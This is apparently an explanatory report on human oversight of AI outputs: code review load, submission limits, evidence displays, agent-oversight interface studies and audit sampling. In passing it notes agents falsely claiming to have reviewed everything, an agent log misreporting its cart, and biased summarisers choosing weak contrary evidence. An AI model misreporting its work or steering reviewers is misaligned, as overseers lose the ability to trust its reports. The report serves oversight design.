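Reviewers did at least as much work overall as before. These shares and the growth in volume suggest that the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

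He and colleagues found no sign that the code got worse. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", though it fell from 91% to 85%. If reviewers had simply become more lenient, the merge rate would probably have risen.

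These results rule out a sudden collapse in quality better than they rule out a gradual decline. People revert a change only after noticing that something is wrong, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss some defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Counts of known errors can also mislead, because they depend on how many errors people catch. Suppose the agency's model is wrong in 2% of its 100,000 cases and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. They find 1,600 and miss 400. If the number of cases doubles and reviewers catch only 40% of the errors, they still find 1,600 but miss 2,400.

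Code may also be unusually easy to verify. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that programs can check software and that software errors surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment. The agency's decisions are closer to legal work. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses may go away without complaining, and nobody would record an error.

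For work that needs judgement, patent examination is probably a better guide than the flat revert rate at a single software company. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners who had less time for each application after being promoted. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Using AI doesn't necessarily reduce human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in public repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable use of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the paper weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below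 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

Developers are using AI to review code as well as to write it. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents had used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% to decide which changes deserved their attention. Interviews suggested that they were turning to these tools because of the growing volume of code, though the survey could not establish the cause. Reviewers who let AI decide where to look may save a lot of time but are less likely to find what it overlooked.

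### Limits on volume

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes to protect reviewers' attention by limiting how much material reaches them. If V is the number of submissions, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' total time, reviewers can review everything properly only if V × L is no greater than C. Hiring more people raises C, but a load that keeps growing by a fixed percentage will eventually exceed the new capacity too. At 30% growth a year, the load doubles in 2.6 years, so doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only that long. With the same number of reviewers, halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left before overload.

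The proposal limits how many items each person may submit in a given period, once their identity has been checked. A program also estimates the work each item requires from features it can count. A patent application with twice the usual length, number of claims and number of references would score 8 (2 × 2 × 2). Nobody judges the content at this stage, because that would take reviewers' time or require an AI whose judgements also need checking. Reviewers then work through the queue for a fixed number of hours and carry over whatever they don't finish.

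Anyone who exceeds the allowance or the permitted score has to spend time on each extra item. In the paper's example, the submitter waits at an office that verifies their identity. The wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of the item's score to the threshold, so an item at eight times the threshold would take 16 hours. These waits would prevent someone from submitting 100,000 drafts, even though a language model makes them easy to produce.

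The author, Hiroki Naito, presents waiting only to show that such a system is possible and does not recommend it as it stands. Waiting would be hardest on people with disabilities, people far from an office and people in poor countries, while a rich company could hire others to wait. It could also conflict with laws that guarantee prompt processing. Fixed reviewing hours protect reviewers from overload but don't stop the queue from growing.

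Nobody has tried the full design. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, it delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. If submitters learned to game the score within about six years, hiring and training alone did at least as well in most runs. With the full design, half of the demand still exceeded capacity by the tenth year in the median run, compared with 82% under hiring and training alone. But the excess would wait in a visible queue instead of being reviewed carelessly.

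A simple limit on submissions looks more promising than the score or the waiting. In the simulation, it never did worse than hiring and training alone, as long as running it took no resources away from review. The preprint server arXiv introduced such a limit in 2026 and now accepts at most two submissions a month from each person.

Naito intends the full design only for fields where errors are serious, people are accountable for them, anyone may submit, and no mechanical check exists, so it excludes results with sound Lean proofs. The other mathematics manuscripts fit better, but OpenAI published them on its own page, so no journal or preprint server could have limited them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have given mathematicians a smaller and more reliable set to start with.

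The agency can't reasonably limit applications from people who may be entitled to a benefit, but it can limit how many recommendations each official approves. At 20 minutes a file, an official who works 2,000 hours a year can review 6,000 files, so the whole batch of 100,000 would take 17 officials. An agency that could pay for only one would at least have to record that nobody had reviewed the other 94,000.

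## Showing reviewers the evidence behind a summary

An evidence display is an interface that links each claim in a summary to the source passages, screenshots or records it is based on. With these links, an official who can't read 100,000 files could still check much of a model's summary. The caseworkers in the Home Office's asylum pilot had no such links, which may be why some of them saved little time.

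### How an evidence display works

A model or a person first splits the summary into claims that can be true or false separately. "The applicant has lived here since 2019 but earns too much to qualify" contains three: a date of arrival, an income, and a rule that makes this income too high. Each claim then gets a link to whatever supports it. The first two might link to a tenancy agreement and a payslip in the applicant's file. The third needs a link to the agency's rules, because the file can't show what the limit is.

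The reviewer must also be able to open each passage in context. *Human-AI Mechanisms for Scholarly Knowledge Synthesis* (Fok, 2025) describes DimInd, a program that does this for people who review large collections of research papers. It builds a table of short snippets, with a column for each topic the reader cares about. Clicking on a snippet opens a fuller summary, and a button there opens the paper with the relevant paragraphs highlighted. Readers can stop once they have enough to answer their question.

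Some displays also list the model's assumptions and unsuccessful searches, which have no passage to link to. For example, the model may have treated two people at one address as a household, or searched a file for proof of income and found none. Both affect the decision, and without the list the reviewer would have to guess at them.

Links make checking faster, but it still takes time. Suppose the agency's model writes a ten-claim digest of each file, and an official needs 15 seconds to open a passage and compare it with the claim. Checking every claim would take 150 seconds a file, or about 4,200 hours for the batch, versus 13,900 hours for reading all the files. A single official with 72 seconds per file could check fewer than five of the ten claims.

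### Quotations, citations, screenshots and diagrams

Displays differ in what they let a reviewer check quickly and in what they tend to hide.

| Form of evidence | Easy to check | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Whether the words appear in the source | A nearby sentence that changes their meaning |
| Citation | Whether the passage supports the claim | Claims that have no citation |
| Highlighted screenshot | What an agent had on its screen | Anything further down the page, or on pages it never opened |
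| Process diagram | Whether a step is missing or out of order | A step that the agent carried out badly |

Unlike the other forms, a quotation can be checked by a simple program that searches the file for the exact words, so nobody has to spend time looking for invented quotations. But the search doesn't show whether a quotation is fair. For example, a digest might quote "her pay fell to £900 in March" from an employer's letter but omit the rest of the paragraph, which explains that she took two weeks of unpaid leave and has since returned to full pay.

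A citation gives the model more freedom to paraphrase, so the reader has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Two measures of citation accuracy are easy to confuse. Suppose a report makes 20 claims and cites sources for 16 of them, and 12 of those citations support their claims. Then 75% of the citations are accurate, but only 60% of the claims have a citation that supports them. The second figure is more useful to a reviewer, because a supplier could raise the first by citing sources only for the easiest claims.

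People tend to take the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, so a bad citation can do more harm than no citation if the reader doesn't open it. Opening it prevents most of that harm.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Researchers have tried many ways of explaining AI advice to the people who use it, with disappointing results. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that this is because an explanation improves someone's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the advice. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, for example by listing the factors that carried the most weight, and this seldom shows whether the answer is right.

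Their main example is a maze. If a model draws a path through the maze, a person can trace the path much faster than they could solve the maze. The path is a certificate in the sense used earlier. But if the model's answer is that no path exists, there is no path to check. If the model draws a path that runs through a wall, the person knows that path is wrong but not whether another one exists.

Highlighting a passage in the source can be enough to verify the answer to some questions but not others. A highlighted sentence in a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to show that a review is favourable, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. Many of the agency's cases probably involve both kinds of question. A payslip can show whether an applicant earns more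 than the limit, but no single passage can establish whether their account of a missing payslip is credible.

Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from published experiments, asking whether people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's advice. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. This division is cleaner than one would expect from such varied experiments. Because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public, the comparison is better treated as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

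Even a poor model can help people who can verify its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI that labels images correctly only 10% of the time assists a person who is right 80% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and label the rest themselves, which raises their accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

So for a single decision, the evidence doesn't have to be what the model relied on. If a payslip shows that an applicant earns too much, the refusal is right even if the model's reasoning was bad. The reasoning still matters when someone is approving a procedure for reuse, as in the fruit fly laboratory.

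### Three studies at Microsoft Research

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about these displays. It reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

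In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using the ordinary display, which lists every step the agent takes alongside summaries and screenshots. They could edit the agent's plan or take over its browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the final result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve to calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

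Participants often missed the agent's errors in the aquarium task. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three arrived at the right answer. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. In the pizza task, one participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, though the browser showed two. Participants complained that the steps and screenshots were long and repetitive, and many looked closely only when something in the final answer seemed odd.

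In the second study, the researchers tried three shorter displays for tasks that the agent had already finished:

- a **flowchart** of the agent's main actions
- a short text with **citations**, in which underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots
- a **specification**, which listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, with a tick for each requirement met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

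All three linked to highlighted screenshots, and participants could still consult the full trace. They then judged whether the agent's answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given.

| Display | Right when the agent was wrong | Right when the agent was correct | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
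| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it shows the process but omits most of the detail where the mistakes were. Others were reassured when they found evidence for every criterion they could think of, or did not open all of the screenshots.

These percentages are uncertain because they represent only 9, 12 and 15 right judgements out of 23, so the best and worst displays are six judgements apart. Each display also had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so one unusually hard task could account for much of the gap. Eight of the participants had already taken part in the first study. People using the specification took longer and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations,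 so some of the specification's advantage may have come from extra reading. But time can't fully explain the differences, because on the wrong answers people spent longer with the flowchart than with the citations and still did worse.

The third study was better controlled. The researchers built the specification into the agent's trace, so that participants could click a requirement or assumption to see the highlighted text and screenshots behind it. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown. The interface also linked to the websites. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and which tasks appeared with which interface. They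 asked participants to answer within about five minutes and let them use the web freely.

The table gives the results, with counts worked out from the published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

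Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. People caught errors faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), were barely more accurate overall (g = 0.18), and were much more confident when they missed an error (g = 0.85).

Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because participants rejected none of the correct answers, whereas they had rejected two with the ordinary trace. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. This is a poor result for oversight, since a reviewer's main job is to stop wrong answers. A reviewer who misses the same errors with more confidence may also be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

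The study had only 12 participants, so its results are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which includes both a moderate harm and a large benefit. The interval for speed, from −1.54 to 0.12, includes no effect. The interval for confidence, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes no effect and is based on 11 missed errors in each condition. Many participants also redid the task themselves on the web, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

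The ticks are a likely reason for the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the specifications by hand and followed the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside it. A real system would probably have the same weakness if it built the display from the agent's account. It might also add new mistakes, because a model would have to do the work that the researchers did by hand.

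### Missing evidence as bad news

A reviewer might also learn something from evidence that isn't shown. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can hide what they know but can't lie about it. These sellers already know the facts when they choose what to reveal, whereas the prosecutor in the persuasion model described earlier commits to a test before knowing its result. Grossman and Milgrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the sellers gain nothing by hiding the facts.

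Suppose an inspector grades each supplier's summariser from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely, and suppliers may publish their grade or keep quiet. If everyone kept quiet, customers would assume the average grade of 3, so suppliers with a 4 or 5 would publish. Customers would then know that the silent suppliers have a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so suppliers with a 3 would publish as well. The remaining grades, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so suppliers with a 2 would publish too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with only the suppliers with a 1 keeping quiet, which lets customers infer their grade.

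This works only if customers are sceptical of silence. If they kept assuming that a silent supplier was average, suppliers graded 1 or 2 could hide their grades and be treated as a 3. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player has private information and chooses whether to share it with the other. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. The informed players correctly predicted, on average, how the others would react, so they had good reason to withhold bad news.

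Reviewers of AI output rarely get that kind of feedback, so there is little reason to expect experience to make the agency's official more suspicious of gaps.

Customers in the model know that every supplier has a grade, but even a very suspicious official who sees no mention of a second benefit can't tell whether the AI found one and left it out, looked and found nothing, or never looked. An official who treated every possible gap as bad news would have to refuse everybody. The display can remove much of this ambiguity by having a fixed line for each fact that the decision depends on, which the AI must fill in as found, contradicted, searched for without success, or not searched for. The official can then easily spot a missing entry and has good reason to treat it as a warning.

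### Checking one claim out of several

Fixed lines don't help the official decide which of them to check. That choice matters when there isn't time to check every claim, as in the example of 72 seconds per file. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied a listener who must accept or reject a request that depends on several facts, but has time to check only one. The speaker knows all the facts and wants the listener to accept whatever they are.

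One of their examples fits the agency well. Suppose an applicant qualifies by meeting at least two of three conditions: low income, local residence, and a dependent child. Every combination is equally likely, so half the applicants qualify. The summariser is biased towards approval, and the official can open one document per file.

Under the best rule, the summariser names two conditions that the applicant supposedly meets, and the official tosses a coin to choose one and approves the applicant if the document confirms it. Everyone who qualifies is approved, because the summariser can name two conditions they meet. If an applicant meets only one, the summariser has to include a condition the applicant doesn't meet, and the official has an even chance of checking that one.

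| Conditions met | Applicants in the batch | Chance of approval | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,500 | 0% | 0 |
| One | 37,500 | 50% | 18,750 |
| Two | 37,500 | 100% | 0 |
| Three | 12,500 | 100% | 0 |

The official is wrong in 18,750 of the 100,000 cases, or three in sixteen. If the official ignored the summariser and always checked income, the error rate would be one in four. If the summariser chooses which document to display, and the official approves whenever that document confirms one condition, all 37,500 applicants who meet only one condition are approved. Having the official choose by coin toss instead halves the number of mistakes, and the official opens the same number of documents.

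The coin toss also matters, because if the official always checked the first condition, the summariser could always put the true one first, and all 37,500 would again get through.

No rule can do better with a single check. Suppose one applicant meets the income and residence conditions, a second meets only the income condition, and a third meets only the residence condition. The summariser can make the same claim for all three. Checking income doesn't separate the first from the second, and checking residence doesn't separate the first from the third. So under any rule, the chances of a wrong decision on these three applicants must add up to at least one. Glazer and Rubinstein apply this reasoning to each pair of conditions and show that the eight possible combinations must produce at least 1.5 mistakes in total, which is the same three in sixteen.

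A second check would remove every mistake in this example, because the official could check both named conditions. In practice, a document may be forged or ambiguous, and few decisions depend on just three facts that an official can look up. The listener in the model also has no way to punish a false claim. An agency that fined its supplier for each false claim it found might need far fewer checks to discourage them.

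Most evidence displays today resemble the worst version of the example, in which the interested party chooses what the reviewer sees. *Selected Facts* studies this situation with a model that its introduction calls the mirror image of Glazer and Rubinstein's. The sender picks the facts, and the receiver can't obtain any others. A search box over the whole file would be a simple way to give the official back some of that choice.

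### Facts that no claim points to

The main objection to evidence displays is that reviewers can use them to check what a summary says but not to find what it leaves out. Every link may lead to a passage that fully supports its claim, while the fact that should have decided the case is on a page with no link. One participant in the third Microsoft study made the same complaint about the agent's search: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

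In the insurance illustration, the underwriter's packet gave a past loss as $180,000 but left out that the loss was still under investigation. If the figure had linked to the original loss record, the underwriter would probably have seen the investigation mentioned beside it. Opening a cited passage in context can reveal missing words when they are close to the cited ones, as dropped hedges and conditions often are. But no link would have led to the broker's note about pending litigation, because nothing in the packet mentioned litigation.

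A list of requirements can reveal omissions of that second kind. If the packet had required an entry for pending litigation, a blank one would have prompted a question. One participant in Microsoft's second study preferred the specification because it was the only display that showed what the agent couldn't find. But such a list covers only the facts someone thought to include, and its entries are only as reliable as whoever fills them in.

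Another response is to show contrary evidence. Fok and Weld discuss systems that set out the evidence for and against several options without recommending one, so the person has to stay active in the decision. This takes more effort, but it might prevent people from settling on the first answer they see.

Another of their maze examples suggests why seeing several options might help, although in this one the AI does recommend an option, naming one of three exits as the nearest. They predict that drawing only the path to that exit wouldn't help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would let people compare them. They haven't tested this. A person can also see only which of the three drawn paths is shortest, not whether there is a shorter route that the model didn't draw. The agency's official would have a similar problem when comparing the best passage for approval with the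 best passage against it, since the model may have missed a stronger one.

Suppose the model searches every file for a reason to refuse, and finds it in 4,500 of the 5,000 files that contain one. The official sees an empty box for the other 95,500 files, 500 of which should have had an entry. An empty box is right 99.5% of the time, which may be good enough for many decisions. If the model finds only half of the reasons, 2,500 files that contain one have an empty box, but an empty box looks the same in both cases. A summariser that gains from approval would also have reason to choose weak contrary passages. Giving the search to a second model with the opposite incentive is one of the ideas behind AI debate.

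Coverage counts show the reviewer how much of the source data the system has processed. DimInd does this partly, by grouping papers into categories and showing how many fall into each. For the agency, a useful count might show that the model searched 96,000 files for a second benefit and couldn't open the other 4,000 because they were unreadable scans. The official still wouldn't know what those 4,000 files contained but could remove them from the batch.

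The software that delivers the files should produce these counts, because agents often claim to have reviewed everything when they haven't. Even an accurate count can mislead. Under the lenient measure that Smyth and colleagues used, the agency's model could cover all 100,000 files by reading one line of each. Counting words would be stricter, but a model can read every word of a file and still leave the one important line out of its summary.

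## Auditing by sample

An official who can't read 100,000 files can still read a few hundred properly. An audit sample is a set of cases chosen by a stated rule and checked in full against the source data. It avoids the main weakness of evidence displays because the auditor reads the whole file, including the pages that no link points to. At 20 minutes a file, 300 files take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. What the official can conclude about the other 99,700 depends on how the agency chose the 300 and how well the auditors checked them.

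### Setting up the audit

Before drawing a sample, the agency needs a tamper-evident record. Otherwise, once the supplier learned which files the auditors would open, it could correct the recommendations for those files and leave the rest alone without being detected. To create the record, a program computes a digital fingerprint of every file, recommendation, reason and summary, and the agency lodges the fingerprints with an outsider. If anyone later changed even one character, the new fingerprint would not match the lodged one.

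Some election audits have a similar rule. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) describes comparison audits, in which the voting system must commit to its reading of the ballots before anyone compares that reading with the paper. A fingerprint can show only that nobody has since altered the record, not that the record was true or complete to begin with.

The agency then defines an error, for example as a recommendation that a qualified official would reverse after applying the rules to the full file. It should do this before anyone sees results, because errors are easy to explain away afterwards. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) reports on a survey of six large accounting firms. One firm prohibited its auditors from treating an error in a sample as an anomaly and leaving it out when they projected errors to the other items. Another allowed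 this and said it happened in less than half of its sampling tests.

The definition of an error also has to cover files that nobody can check. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, auditors testing a control should ordinarily count an item they can't examine as a failure. Under that rule, an unreadable scan would be an error until someone found a better copy.

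Next, someone independent of the supplier draws the files, using random numbers generated after the agency has fixed the record. Neither the supplier nor the model can then take special care over the files that the auditors will open. According to the PCAOB standard, auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The agency should therefore draw from its own register of applications, because files that the model skipped may not appear in the model's list of recommendations.

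The auditors should work blind, writing down their own decision before they see the model's. This prevents the anchoring described earlier. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) used a strict version to audit 400 pairs of test cases drawn at random from 6,913. Three reviewers examined each pair. They saw the governing rule and the evidence, but not the reference answer, the models' judgements or each other's answers. They made a first judgement before learning what the edit between the two cases was meant to change. Then they settled their disagreements against the text and recorded their reasons. The researchers took the labels on the original cases as correct, so the audit couldn't detect mistakes in those labels.

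Reading each file three times would cut the agency's sample from 300 files to 100. The agency could use fewer readings per file by having one blind auditor read each file and bringing in a second only when the first disagrees with the model, since the first auditor may be wrong. This would miss any file where the first auditor and the model made the same mistake.

Finally, the agency decides in advance what result will trigger a wider check, because otherwise an official under pressure to finish could decide that a bad result is tolerable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing whether AI researchers understand the work they are responsible for, with consequences set beforehand. A failed audit would pause any release that depends on the work, and repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything.

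The best response also depends on the cause of the error. If the model misread a rule about foreign payslips, the agency should check every file with a foreign payslip instead of drawing more files at random.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a share p of the files are wrong. A random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The detection probability, the chance that the audit finds at least one error, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

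When a sample contains no errors, the official can calculate the highest error rate, p, that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of n items. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of operations on more than 30 patients.

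If the agency's auditors find no errors in 300 files, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. The official can therefore be reasonably confident that no more than about 1,000 of the 100,000 recommendations are wrong, but can't rule out 900. The table shows how quickly the chance of finding an error in an audit of this size falls as errors become rarer.

| Wrong files in the batch | Chance that 300 draws find one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
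|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 300 |
| 200 | 45% | 1,500 |
| 20 | 6% | 13,900 |

The formula gives about 15,000 draws for the last row, but it assumes that the auditors might draw the same file twice. Since they don't, 13,900 are enough. Checking that many would still take more than 4,600 hours.

A clean result is easy to oversell, so it helps to report the chance that the audit missed something. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, gives an example with 96 runs of an agent. If the event the auditors are looking for never occurs in those runs, they can put its probability below 4.7% with 99% confidence. But if the event happens in 1% of runs, the audit had a 38% chance of missing it. Readers can't work out either figure when an organisation doesn't publish its sample size, as with the Home Office's dip sample of asylum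 decisions.

Financial auditors often use much smaller samples. In the PCAOB standard's example, an auditor who finds no failures among 60 items may conclude that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed 5%. The parameters that Christensen and colleagues collected imply samples of 22 to 59 items for tests of controls.

A limit of 5% would allow 5,000 wrong decisions in the agency's batch. Accountants can tolerate that limit because a failed control, such as a missing signature on a payment, often does no harm, and because they can run other tests on the same accounts. The agency would be wrong to copy the sample size of 60 without those tests.

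### Errors that auditors overlook

These calculations assume that an auditor who opens a file containing an error notices it. The PCAOB standard warns that auditors may fail to recognise a misstatement in a document they examine, and would then miss it even if they examined every item. If the agency's auditors catch 65% of the errors in the files they open, a clean sample of 300 puts the 1% limit only on errors they would have caught. Dividing 1% by 0.65 gives a limit for all errors of about 1.5%, or 1,500 files.

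Small changes in this catch rate can greatly change how many cases need human review. *READY or Not* (2026), which assesses whether AI agents are reliable enough to deploy, recalculated its results under different assumptions about the people who review difficult cases, while keeping the agents' performance the same. Lowering the reviewers' assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies examined qualified only by sending every case to a person.

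An organisation can measure the catch rate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue. Airports have done this for years with software that projects X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these projections, involving 728 screeners at a European airport, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

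About 100 events per screener gave a reasonably reliable score, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed at least a tenth of them. The scores also predicted who would do well in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is encouraging because screeners in an earlier study judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic.

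The agency could seed an error by taking a file on which experts have agreed on the right decision and attaching a wrong recommendation. A blind auditor catches the error by reaching the experts' decision. The agency must remove these files before it sends out any decisions.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) uses seeded attempts in the same way to test safeguards on AI systems. If reviewers catch all n of them, the 95% lower limit on their catch rate is 0.05^(1/n), so catching all of 30 seeded errors gives a lower limit of about 90%. This rate covers only the cases reviewers check, so they stop a smaller share of all errors when some cases go unchecked. In the paper's worked example, reviewers catch 85% of the bad cases they check and can check 600 cases a day. At 1,644 cases a day, they stop only 31% of the bad ones, and stopping 75% would take 1,451 checks a day.

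Seeding can also overstate how well auditors catch errors. People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, so auditors who find a seeded error in every tenth file may be more alert than they would be if one file in 5,000 were wrong. Blind review should reduce this effect, because the auditor has to decide every file rather than just scan for something unusual. Seeding also tests only for mistakes that someone thought to plant.

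### Aiming at the riskiest files

If some files are more likely to be wrong, auditors can find more errors by checking those files more often, which is called risk-weighted sampling. Suppose a risk score picks out 5,000 files, perhaps those with foreign documents or conflicting dates, and these contain 16 of the batch's 20 errors. The auditors draw 150 files from the 5,000 and 150 from the other 95,000. Their chance of finding at least one error is about 39%, compared with 6% if they drew all 300 at random from the whole batch.

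| How the auditors draw 300 files | 16 of the 20 errors are in the risky group | All 20 errors are in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 6% | 6% |
| 150 from each group | 39% | 3% |
| All from the risky group | 63% | 0% |

If the risk score is wrong and all 20 errors are outside the group it marks as risky, splitting the sample between the two groups halves the auditors' chances of finding an error. Sampling only the risky files would leave them with no chance, yet a clean result would look just as reassuring.

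*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked automated hiring decisions by a measure of bias. The top 5% contained 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, compared with 6% in a random selection of the same size. The top 1% already contained half of them. The paper concludes that the remaining decisions need no review, but this goes too far, since 45% of the harmed candidates were outside the top 5%.

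An auditor who oversamples risky files must also correct for it when estimating the overall error rate. In the 150/150 split, each sampled risky file represents 33 files in the batch, and each of the other sampled files represents 633. Three errors in the risky sample and one in the other sample therefore suggest about 730 errors in the batch (3 × 33 + 633). Applying the uncorrected rate of four errors in 300 files to the whole batch would give an estimate of about 1,300.

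Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose a method that adjusts for unreliable confidence scores as it runs. Each AI decision comes with a confidence score, and a person checks every decision below a threshold and a small random share of those above it. When a spot check finds an error above the threshold, the threshold rises sharply, because there are probably many similar errors that nobody checked. When a person finds an error below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly. With a 5% spot-check rate and a target of letting 10% of errors escape, the upward step is 170 times as large as the downward one.

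This method keeps the share of errors that escape close to the target even if the confidence scores are poor, although poor scores mean more checking. Purely random auditing would have to cover 90% of decisions to meet the same target. In tests on screening harmful requests, annotating interviews and labelling data, escape rates were mostly near the target. In the interview test, a stronger model stood in for the human auditor.

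The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. The gap between the actual and target escape rates is at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where η sets the step size and γ is the spot-check rate. If both are 0.05, the gap is at most two percentage points for 2,000 expected errors, but for 20 the limit is 200 percentage points, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100.

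The method also assumes that auditors never miss an error. If they caught only 65% of errors, a nominal escape rate of 10% would actually be about 42%, because the 35% they can't recognise would also get through.

### Checking what the model passed over

Reviewers who look only at the cases a model has flagged can't tell how many it missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by showing that a reviewer would learn the same things from the flagged files even if every unflagged file were also a problem. In the earlier example of the official who read only the odd-looking files, a random sample of 300 from the other 95,000 would have contained about four of the 1,400 errors in those files.

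They also show that auditors can't avoid most of the checking by choosing files cleverly. Ruling out m missed items in a pool of N takes on the order of N/m checks, even if the auditor has read every flagged item and chooses each new file based on the last. Suppose the agency's model recommends granting 70,000 applications because it found no reason to refuse them. To rule out 100 or more missed reasons with 95% confidence, the auditors would need to check a random sample of about 2,100 applications and find no missed reasons.

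Lawyers call this an elusion test. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a huge collection, and it usually finds them with search terms or software. The documents left over are called the null set. According to the law firm Sidley, these are the documents that matched no search term and those the party reviewed and judged irrelevant. The party then reviews a random sample of the null set for anything it should have handed over.

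Deal Genius ran one such test in a patent dispute with O2COOL over a cooling fan worn round the neck. According to the decision published by FindLaw, the company sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two more that it had to produce. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 490 such documents, with a 95% upper limit of about 1,550.

Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the search had already found. If it found 10,000, it missed about 5%, but if it found 500, it missed about half. For this reason, ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that a sample of the null set alone can overestimate recall, the share of relevant documents a search finds. It recommends also sampling the documents reviewers marked as relevant or irrelevant. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated"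 how accurately samples can estimate recall.

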